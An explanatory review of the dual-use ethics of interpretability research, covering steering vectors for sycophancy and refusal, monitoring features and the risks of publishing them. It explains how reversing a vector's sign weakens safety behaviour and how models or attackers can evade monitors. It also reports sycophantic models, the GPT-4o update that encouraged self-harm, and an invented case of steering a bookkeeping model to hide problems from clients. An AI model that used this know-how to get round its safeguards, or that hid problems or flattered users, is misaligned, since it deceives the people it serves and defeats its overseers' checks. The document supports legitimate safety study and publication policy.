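# Ethical and safety review of interpretability research on controlling a model's safety behaviour

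## Why a finding about a model's safety behaviour can be used in two ways

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and avoid certain harms. The further training gives a model its safety behaviours, such as declining dangerous requests or reporting a problem honestly instead of giving a more pleasing answer. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the internal computation it produces, and they mostly do not understand that computation.

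Some interpretability researchers have found internal signals that accompany a safety behaviour and also help to cause it. Anyone who can strengthen such a signal can usually weaken it too, so a paper about it is useful both to people who protect models and to people who want to remove that protection. Before the paper appears, someone has to decide how much to publish and who may see the rest. An ethics review, in which people other than the authors assess a project's possible harms, can inform that decision.

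### Reading a signal and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. Activations depend on the text the model is processing, unlike parameters, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

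A single entry in the list rarely means much, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. The 4,096 numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call any such structure a feature if its strength predicts the presence of the concept and altering it alters the related behaviour. They warn that a direction which changes a behaviour may be only one of several ways in which the model represents it.

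Prediction and alteration lead to different applications, monitoring and steering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as separate goals of the field. Monitoring reads the activations without changing them. In the simplest version, a program multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adds up the products. A high total means the feature is strongly present, and an operator can set an alarm at some threshold. Steering changes the activations as the model runs.

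The same features can support both uses. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers in steps, first making them more flattering each time and then less. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to get 65,536 candidate features, and kept those whose strength rose steadily with the flattery or with its opposite.

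A simple classifier reading these features sorted answers into flattering, neutral and rejecting with 98.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the text alone. When the researchers set the flattering features to zero, the model scored 0.33 on a flattery scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for an earlier steering method. The evidence for control is much weaker than the evidence for detection, because the steering test had only 50 scenarios with widely scattered scores, and a plain written instruction to the model also reached 0.33.

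### Steering a model away from flattery

The general formula for steering is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length as h, pointing in the direction of the change. The coefficient α is a single number whose size sets the strength of the change and whose sign sets whether it is along v or opposite to it. The result, h′, replaces h, and the later layers compute from it. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Morise (2026) points out in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that an operator can switch it on or off while the model runs.

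An invented example with two entries instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. The monitor's reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 3 the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the reading rises to 5. With α = −3 it becomes (0.2, −1.4) and the reading falls to −1. The reading moves by exactly α in either direction, so a vector that works as a gauge is also a candidate for a lever. (Whether the model's behaviour follows the reading is something only an experiment can settle.)

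Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with a medical chatbot. A user reports having passed out for a few seconds that morning, and the chatbot recommends going to hospital. The user objects that it was probably stress, and the chatbot gives way and agrees. To correct this, a developer writes pairs of example texts, one in each pair expressing the wanted behaviour (keeping to an honest assessment under pressure) and the other the unwanted one (changing the answer to please). The developer runs every text through the model and records the activation at one layer, at the last token. The steering vector is the average difference:

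v = average of h over the wanted examples − average of h over the unwanted examples

The developer then adds αv at that layer each time the model produces a token, and the chatbot becomes less likely to abandon its first advice.

That case is hypothetical and includes no measurements, but the technique is several years older. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so subtracting one activation from the other cancelled nearly everything except the behaviour of interest. Producing a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

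### What happens when the sign changes

Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the proposal that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the flattery vector added, the model called it a great idea. With the same vector subtracted, it replied that desserts are high in sugar and fat and that a balanced diet matters. Their vector points towards flattery and the medical chatbot's points away from it, so reducing flattery takes a negative α with the first and a positive α with the second. Which way the vector points is a convention, and anyone who has it can increase or reduce flattery by choosing the sign of α.

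Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured both directions on three small models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran the same vector v with α at −3, 0 and +3, without writing new rules for the reverse case. One unit of α is the natural spread of the activations along v. An AI judge scored the answers for flattery from 0 to 100 on 20 prompts, each built on a plausible but mistaken belief.

| Model | α = −3 | α = 0 (no steering) | α = +3 |
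|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Every score moved in the direction the formula predicts, but by very unequal amounts. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became far more flattering under positive steering and only slightly less so under negative steering; with 20 prompts, those two reductions could be chance. OLMo 3 showed the opposite pattern, which Yang and colleagues attribute to their rule for choosing a layer. In two of the three models, then, flattery was easier to increase than to reduce, which doesn't quite match the claim by Barez and colleagues that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviours as easily as they suppress them. This may be partly because a score starting near 20 has more room to rise than to fall.

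Other experiments support the reversal and show its limits. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the share of flattering answers from Gemma 3 12B varied almost linearly with the steering coefficient, between 63 and 82 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B responded less regularly, especially when a vector made from one kind of flattery (about opinions, say) was used to control another (about facts). *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) compared instruction-trained models, the version the public uses, with the raw models they came from. Positive steering raised flattery and negative steering lowered it in nearly all comparisons on the instruction-trained models, but the effect often did not appear in the raw ones.

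Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that steering with too large a coefficient breaks a model; one of theirs began repeating "the truth that is the truth". They also found that reducing flattery does not require a vector made for that purpose. Vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, taken from a public collection whose makers had not been studying flattery, achieved on average 68 per cent (on Gemma 2 27B) and 98 per cent (on Qwen 3 32B) of the reduction that a purpose-built vector gave. Some of the effect on Qwen may be unspecific, since random vectors also lowered flattery. Even so, people who publish a vector cannot count on knowing all its uses.

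Steering can strengthen or weaken a safety behaviour. For example, a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues identified a direction along which steering makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. A defender who publishes the vector, the layer and a working value of the steering coefficient α also gives others what they need to steer the model the opposite way. Monitoring has a related weakness, because an attacker who learns which features a monitor uses can look for inputs that don't activate them.

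Using a finding to make a model safer, however, requires more reliability than using it to cause harm. Steering vectors often lose strength on inputs unlike the examples used to create them. This is a serious defect for the medical chatbot, where the correction has to hold for every patient, but it matters less to someone who wants a bad answer, because they can keep trying until they get one.

### Who can reach a model's internals

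Steering requires white-box access, which is the ability to read or change a model's internals as well as send it text. Who has that access depends mainly on how the developer releases the model.

Anyone can download, inspect and alter the parameters of an open-weight model (most parameters are called weights), so anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu models in the flattery experiments are all open-weight. Some developers also release training data and intermediate versions, which Yang and colleagues needed to trace where in training the flattery arose, but a model can be open-weight without these. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own machines, and customers send and receive text. Only the developer's staff and any outsiders it admits have white-box access.

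Who can use a published vector therefore depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model's customers cannot apply the vector, but its developer can use it for protection. On an open-weight model, whoever runs the model sets the steering coefficient α. The developer may recommend protective steering but cannot make people who download the model keep it on. Barez and colleagues make the same point about safety filters, which users can remove from a downloaded model, and add that the developer can hardly take the release back.

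Publicly released research tools matter here too. Bohacek and colleagues intervened at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B because it was the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder.

A vector made on an open-weight model does not transfer directly to a closed one, though the method for finding it transfers much more easily. Different models arrange their activations differently. For example, Kelkar and colleagues found two role vectors, Scientist and Contrarian, that reduced flattery with a positive coefficient on Gemma and a negative one on Qwen.

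### Dual-use research and information hazards

Research is dual-use when people can use it both to protect and to harm. Barez and colleagues describe interpretability techniques as inherently dual-use and recommend responsible disclosure while defending open research. The term describes a result's possible uses but doesn't indicate how likely the harm is, how large it would be, or whether an attacker could have caused it without the paper.

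An information hazard is a narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a claimed steering vector that does not work is not an information hazard, though it may waste people's time.

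Three of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply closely to interpretability. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in this case, the vector and the code that applies it. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, or a demonstration that something is possible, which may be all a capable developer needs. The knowledge that one direction strongly influences a safety behaviour is an idea hazard, and withholding the vector does not remove it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people take secrecy as a sign that the information is valuable. He says his catalogue does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so placing a result in it does not determine whether it should be published.

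Researchers doing nearly the same work can judge its risks differently. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that others could use their method to steer models towards undesirable behaviour, and they call for governance and monitoring. Yang and colleagues, who tested steering in both directions, anticipate no major adverse risks from publication. Flattery in small open-weight models is a mild case, so either statement is defensible. The difference would matter more if the behaviour were more dangerous. Someone other than the authors can examine a project at five points.

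- **Funding:** A funder can ask about misuse before the work begins and attach conditions to the grant.
- **The institution:** The university or institute that employs the researchers can have a committee examine the plan.
- **The laboratory:** An AI company can decide which of its staff's findings may leave the company, and in what detail.
- **The conference:** Reviewers can assess the paper's risks along with its science and ask for changes before accepting it.
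- **Release:** The authors, and the websites that host their files, can decide which code, vectors and models to post and who may download them.

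## The arguments for publishing and for holding back

The debate over publishing interpretability research concerns three possible harms. First, understanding how a model works may help researchers build more capable models, which may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Second, someone could misuse a published finding to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Third, future models may evade the tools that researchers publish for detecting deception.

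A finding can be risky in one of these ways and harmless in the others. A steering vector that weakens refusals in a small open-weight model may help a person who wants a dangerous answer, but it does not help a company build a larger model. An account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt might help the company but not that person. AI safety researchers conducted much of the debate on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2022 and 2023. It was mostly about capabilities, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to research on safety behaviours.

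### The case for closing some research

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, asked researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the most capable AI systems. He considered interpretability some of the best safety research that many people can pursue in small steps, and he guessed that in 2023 it was not yet close to dangerous insights. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would first come across serious capability improvements, and would have to go private before it did.

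Soares wanted researchers who kept their work closed to form a network across organisations, share findings freely with one another, and commit not to use them to make AI more powerful. He conceded that narrower sharing slows research, and said it was much more urgent to close open work aimed directly at capabilities. He left researchers to weigh these considerations themselves.

The most substantial reply to Soares's post came from 1a3orn, who thought he was picturing interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a small group could perhaps find in private. If progress depends instead on good software tools, it needs thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add options, as happened with the programming libraries behind modern AI. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone can look inside their models. Another reader argued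 that if cautious researchers stop sharing, the fastest progress may come from teams who share everything and expect safety to take care of itself.

Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, took the argument for restraint further. They advised researchers to consider safer topics outside interpretability, then safer topics within it, and otherwise to choose carefully who sees their results. They thought studying a model's values was much safer than studying its plans, because knowledge of how a model plans could improve its planning. They also thought it was much safer to make models understandable to humans than to other AI systems, which might use the knowledge to improve themselves. Researchers have since taken the riskier approach, and Barez and colleagues describe language models that choose and run interpretability tools on other models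 without human involvement. It is not clear that current tools for examining a model's internals make these agents better at the job.

Shovelain and Mckernon acknowledged that if their advice led safety-minded people to leave the field, commercial researchers might carry on the same work with less care. They suspected that the effect would be small, since commercial researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones.

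### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

One of their examples was DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which worked out how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing power and led directly to a stronger model. The study compared models by size and performance without examining their internal computation, so it is weak evidence about interpretability.

A better example is H3, a model design from December 2022 that *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023) examines. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the others, so the computation grows as n², where n is the length of the text. H3 largely replaces attention with a method whose computation grows as n log n. When a text goes from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, n² grows 100-fold and n log n grows about 13-fold. H3's designers credited a study by the AI company Anthropic of induction heads,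 small components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give a later example in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They write that the work on induction heads directly influenced Mamba, another alternative to attention. They present this as a success and think the field should aim for better performance as well as safety. They name Soares, Shovelain and Mckernon among those who see such gains as a dual-use problem. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also treats the improvements that came from studying attention as a point in the field's favour. Both camps accept that interpretability has helped to improve models, but they disagree about whether that is a drawback.

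The size of the effect is harder to establish. In September 2023, before Mamba appeared, a commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had reached the best models. The commenter added that a single one could matter a great deal, so the lack of examples proved little. Orgad and colleagues do not estimate how much later Mamba would have appeared without the earlier research.

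Another commenter judged the whole field harmful on balance, because improving capabilities is easier than making models safe and has more people working on it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because another method adds little where many already exist, while a workable approach to a hard problem may be worth a lot. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that interpretability has supplied such an approach.

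### Deciding project by project

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out a middle position in 2023. They hold that there is no general answer about whether to publish, and that the decision depends on how much a project helps alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, compared with how much it helps capabilities. Shovelain and Mckernon recommend their account for its treatment of what to share with whom.

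A basic discovery about how neural networks work is riskier to publish than a method for detecting something in a model, because the discovery could change how developers design or train the next model. Another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Most of the direct safety benefit may come from a fairly small group of specialists. A private document or a specialist forum can reach them, whereas a conference paper reaches many people mainly interested in stronger models. Publication is also hard to undo. A few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm, so five harmless papers are poor evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

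Some critics thought this gave too much weight to small effects. They argued that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that anything which spread interpretability was likely to improve the balance. Others doubted that anyone could apply the criteria. If the same understanding serves both purposes, researchers may not learn which purpose a finding served until years after they publish it. Still others objected that deciding at publication is too late, since a project too dangerous to publish was often a poor choice to begin with.

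The criteria have a more specific defect when applied to research on safety behaviours, because they assess the risk of advancing capabilities rather than the risk of misuse. Shovelain and Mckernon considered detailed work on one particular model fairly safe because it is unlikely to help anyone build a better one. That is reasonable for capabilities, but the opposite can be true for misuse. A precise account of how one widely used model refuses dangerous requests may be very useful to an attacker even if it is no use to the model's competitors. A researcher could publish such an account while following the 2023 criteria to the letter.

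### The claim that defenders gain more

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, had earlier argued that most interpretability tools help safety more than capabilities. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity, though he cautioned that he was not a specialist in that field. Some researchers make a virus more dangerous to learn how to stop it. This creates a dangerous virus but may not lead to a vaccine, and a small change to the virus may defeat any vaccine that is developed. Hobbhahn wanted AI safety research to be more like better ventilation or vaccines against whole families of viruses, which protect people without creating a new threat.

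He gave six reasons for thinking that interpretability does. The most important is that a safety team can act at once on what a tool reveals, for example by switching off a dangerous system, whereas someone who wants a stronger model still has to turn the insight into an improvement. He also thought interpretability was close to necessary for alignment, while developers can improve capabilities by trial and error. Researchers can use the tools on models of any strength, so they do not have to build a more capable one first, and they can use them during training, before release. Ideas from one type of network often carry over to another. Finally, fast automated tools might one day catch a problem as it forms, though he was unsure whether this was realistic.

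Hobbhahn allowed exceptions, since a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage. He worried most about cases where researchers learn enough to improve a system without learning why it improved. His example of a possible risk was an analysis of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. A commenter replied that the analysis was too far from the best models to be worrying, and Hobbhahn thought publishing it had been right on balance. For harder cases, he suggested sharing results with a select group.

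The claim that alignment needs interpretability is open to dispute. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, which found that written instructions and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They still believe that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it. Interpretability may therefore matter more for checking models than for controlling them.

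The argument is even weaker when the concern is misuse. An attacker who has a working method for suppressing a safety behaviour needs no further research, so the delay that Hobbhahn counted on disappears. The defender, like the developer of the medical chatbot, still needs a protection that works on every input. A paper that demonstrates such a method without a remedy is therefore more like the virus research than the ventilation. Whether attackers gain more than defenders also depends on who can reach the model's internals and what attackers could already do.

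*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI held by Columbia University and partners, describes the debate over open models and tools as a continuation of the decades-old argument over publishing security software that both attackers and defenders can use. It also argues that openness lets developers keep control of their own safety tools when a supplier changes a model unexpectedly.

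### Models that evade published tools

Evasion could happen without a human attacker. If researchers publish a detector for dishonest answers, a developer could train a model until the detector stops raising alarms. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to be dishonest in a way the detector misses, which is a reason to keep some tests in reserve. A capable model might also come across a description of the detector in its training text or online.

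Barez and colleagues list several unsolved problems of monitoring, including false alarms, the difficulty of choosing what to watch, and the possibility that models learn to hide suspicious activity. They don't report measuring such hiding in that discussion. Hobbhahn also noted that interpretability tools might fail on a very capable system that tried to hide information.

Withholding a detector from the public protects it only if the developer also keeps it out of training, because a model trained against a secret detector may still learn to evade it. Publishing the detector lets outsiders look for its blind spots before anyone relies on it.

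### What "when warranted" leaves open

In their survey, Barez and colleagues give fuller advice on misuse and count attacks that exploit interpretability among current risks. They discuss steering, monitoring and knowledge editing, which alters a model's parameters to change a particular fact it has stored. Knowledge editing can correct an error or plant a falsehood, and they warn that more precise editing makes undetected attacks more likely.

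Barez and colleagues tell researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours and to "avoid publishing them when warranted". They say researchers should work with a deployed model's developer to fix a failure before releasing a detailed analysis of it. They also say developers should combine several different kinds of safeguard and may test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. But Barez and colleagues reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. They argue that openness allows independent scrutiny and replication, and exposes failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

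Together, the two pieces of advice are that research should continue and most of it should be published in full, but authors should withhold a few detailed analyses. The arguments for openness apply fully to those analyses too. Attackers would most want a detailed explanation of how a model refuses dangerous requests, but other researchers would also most need to check that explanation before trusting the safeguard.

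"When warranted" leaves open how much harm is enough, what to compare it with, who decides, and when to review the decision. If the authors decide, they have careers that depend on publishing, and perhaps an employer that would prefer silence. The advice to repair first may be impossible to follow for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Another of the survey's recommendations could make the phrase more precise, although Barez and colleagues do not use it that way. If a safeguard withstands testing by people who know everything about it, publishing the explanation should add little risk. If it fails, the developer has a reason to ask for time. For a downloaded model that nobody can repair, the test would reveal the danger but not what to do about it.

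Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers an answer to the question of who decides. He proposes a committee for each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert in the subject. The members would have to put five things in writing:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be
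- whether removing some details or limiting access would reduce it
- how much to release, on a scale from full publication to delayed release
- when to reconsider the decision

If any of the five is missing, that is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee's members would sign a public record that something is being withheld, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee. Navaie wants these rules because an exception for dangerous information could otherwise become a cover for selective secrecy. His procedure improves on "when warranted" by making someone answerable, but it doesn't specify how much harm justifies withholding. He tried out his scoring system for research papers on eight examples but reports no trial of the committee.

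### What secrecy costs

Interpretability researchers often make mistakes that only other researchers discover. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained on group operations, mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations or shuffles. One team published an explanation of the method such networks learn in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. The later teams could work from the earlier explanations, whereas if the first had stayed inside a company, its staff might still believe it.

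An error of this kind matters more when the claim is about safety. In their survey, Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no mechanism for deception after examining only 30 per cent of a model's computation. Readers who see only the conclusion, without the full analysis, may miss this gap and think the model is safe. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how much they examined. Researchers could often do this even when they withhold the details.

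Independent checking may be rare already. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, two of them on interpretability, and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Finding no cases in a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent. The result is preliminary because he classified the papers alone, and the measure probably misses some checks, since a paper can rarely cite a replication done after its publication. Even so, it suggests that publication alone does not produce much checking. Withholding the material would prevent most of the checking that does happen.

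Secrecy also gives people unequal access to knowledge. Orgad and colleagues point out that the powerful models behind much of the safety concern are often already closed to outside analysis. A trusted network like the one Soares proposed would add a further barrier. Students, newcomers and researchers in places with few connections to the field would find it harder to join than people the members already knew, yet they might notice what the members had missed. One commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study* wrote that significant barriers to sharing are toxic to building an academic field, and thought this harm outweighed some gain in capabilities.

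## How to judge the risk a publication adds

Anyone deciding whether to withhold an analysis has to compare how much it would help attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to do this. It appeared a year after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Both sides of the debate over the delay borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called the delay "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before announcing it. One of two students who rebuilt the model to show that the delay was futile objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

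Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software apply to AI. Their method covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as faster science and closer public scrutiny of laboratories. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A paper adds little risk if attackers would have discovered the same knowledge themselves or got it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude researchers' common argument that another group will soon publish the same result, since every group could use it to excuse itself. They suggest asking instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

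A publication adds risk only if attackers can also use what they read. This depends on whether they follow research, and on whether the publication contains everything they need or only one piece of a long and expensive project. It also depends on how easily they can use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, in an attack.

A publication is most useful to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. A government agency with its own AI laboratory could probably find a steering vector without help, and someone who has never run a model on their own computer could do little with one. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight mostly helps experts who had narrowly missed it, whereas code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could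 not have paid for the training.

Defenders, too, benefit from a publication only if it tells them something new that they can use. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a remedy once they know of the problem, whether an effective remedy exists, and how much effort it takes to get the remedy to everyone who needs it. For example, the owner of a website can repair it for all visitors at once, while fixing a weakness in door locks requires thousands of building owners to act separately.

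### Why software is a poor guide

Software meets the defenders' conditions unusually well. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix usually removes the flaw completely, and most users receive it automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

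Even so, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. The time between publishing a fix and users receiving it has also become more dangerous. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, the downloadable model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

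Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete defence was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. In nuclear engineering, publication favours attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter.

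Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble software less than AI researchers assumed, because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector for artificial speech might work in principle, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

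Steering exploits a model's trained behaviour, so this argument applies to it only partly. The developer can in principle change the model, but how much that helps depends on who holds copies of the model.

### The factors applied to steering

The first thing to consider is what access the method requires, because this alone can settle how much risk a publication adds. *Selective Steering* (2026), which proposes a steering method, counts the need for white-box access as a limit on misuse. This is a strong limit for closed models, but for open-weight models it excludes only people who lack the hardware or skill.

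Not every attacker needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to the model's own developer. They point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered copy for ordinary users to download. A paper that helps one such team may therefore add more risk than one that slightly helps a thousand amateurs.

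The next factor is whether attackers have an easier route. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A new paper about refusals in an old open-weight model therefore gives little to someone who only wants a model that never refuses. This reasoning does not extend to every safety behaviour. There is much less demand for models that hide their own errors, for example, so they may not be readily available.

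The skill a reader still needs depends on what a publication includes. Withholding only the steering vector barely slows a reader who has the method, the examples and the code, because computing the vector takes only minutes. Most of the skill is needed to choose the examples, the layer and the steering strength, and to notice when steering has damaged the model's other abilities. If a paper reports all of those choices, a beginner can skip the difficult part.

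Experiments can partly answer whether a result transfers to other models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering vectors from one model's activations to another's. Averaged over layers, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering success than vectors made in the target model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had more mixed results. A transferred vector could make a model answer in some languages but not others, and steering the model to follow formatting instructions worked less well. A reviewer should ask for a direct test of the safety behaviour in question, because languages and formats aren't safety behaviours.

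Translation of this kind needs activations from both models, so outsiders cannot use it to control a closed one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that attackers may target closed models indirectly, by studying a similar open-weight model to find weaknesses they share. Providers of closed models would be more likely to notice attempts to probe them directly.

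Closed and open-weight models differ most in the last factor, repair. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its closed model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not recall or patch the copies that people already had. Hosting websites can delete a model, which hinders casual users, but anyone with a stored copy can keep using and sharing it.

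Developers could try to make the next open-weight model harder to alter. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems the most durable method, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole areas of science and engineering, and not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Interpretability researchers mostly steer tendencies like these, so filtering is poorly suited to protecting the behaviours they work on.

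Other remedies are partial. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering can significantly change the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It offers a mitigation but acknowledges that this relies on a simplified picture of how the safeguards work. Morise recommends additional safeguards that process a model's output, but users can remove those from a downloaded model.

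### The comparison as an inequality

Shevlane and Dafoe leave their factors in words. A simple inequality captures most of them, and publication improves security when it holds:

B > A × p × H

A is the number of added actors, meaning people who could carry out the misuse with the publication but not without it. The chance that a given added actor does so within a chosen period, such as a year, is p, and H is the average harm caused by each one who does. The publication's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible that would not be possible without it, is A × p × H. B is the marginal benefit to defence, the harm that defenders prevent in the same period only because of the publication.

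Access, easier routes, skill and transfer all affect A. Repair mainly affects B, although a quick repair also lowers H by ending the misuse sooner. B and H have to be measured in the same unit, which is easy for amounts of money and much harder for a loss of trust.

The word "marginal" applies to benefits as well as risks. If a private message to the developer would lead to the same repair, the repair is not a benefit of publishing. Authors can also compare the marginal risk and benefit of each version they might release, since leaving out the code lowers the risk and usually the benefit too.

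### An invented example

In this invented case, a team studies a language model that keeps accounts for small businesses. The developer has trained it to tell its user about problems, such as a payment it could not match or a total it had to guess. The team finds an internal direction that controls this honesty, so they can steer the model to report more problems or to withhold them.

The likely attacker is an operator, a company that runs the model and sells the bookkeeping service, and that might prefer its clients to hear about fewer faults. The clients are the victims, and they cannot check how the operator has set the model. The team measures harm by the number of hidden problems, meaning serious problems that a client never hears about, and compares publishing with telling only the developer.

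Suppose first that the model is open-weight. The team estimates that 200 operators could apply a published vector but could not have found it themselves and have no easier way to get the same effect. It estimates that each has a 2 per cent chance of misusing the vector in a given year, and expects each misuser to hide 500 problems. The marginal risk is 200 × 0.02 × 500 = 2,000 hidden problems a year.

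Publication would benefit honest operators, whose copies of the model accidentally hide a total of 6,000 problems a year. If operators with a fifth of these problems adopt protective steering, and it catches half of their problems, publication prevents 6,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 600 a year. Since 600 is less than 2,000, the team should not publish the full version.

If the model is closed, the only people added are ten outside specialists to whom the developer has given white-box access, so the marginal risk is 10 × 0.02 × 500 = 100. The developer can repair its own model after a private report, so that repair doesn't count towards B. Publication would still help other companies look for the same fault in their models. The example sets this benefit at 600 as well, so that only access differs between the two cases. The benefit exceeds the risk, so the team should publish.

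Access changed the verdict by changing A, the number of added actors. Each added actor accounts for an average of 0.02 × 500 = 10 hidden problems a year, so with a benefit of 600 the verdict changes at 60 added actors. Other facts can also move A above or below 60.

| Case | Added actors (A) | Marginal risk (A × p × H) | Benefit (B) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, no easier route | 200 | 2,000 | 600 | Do not publish in full |
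| Closed | 10 | 100 | 600 | Publish |
| Open-weight, but 180 of the 200 operators have an easier route | 20 | 200 | 600 | Publish |
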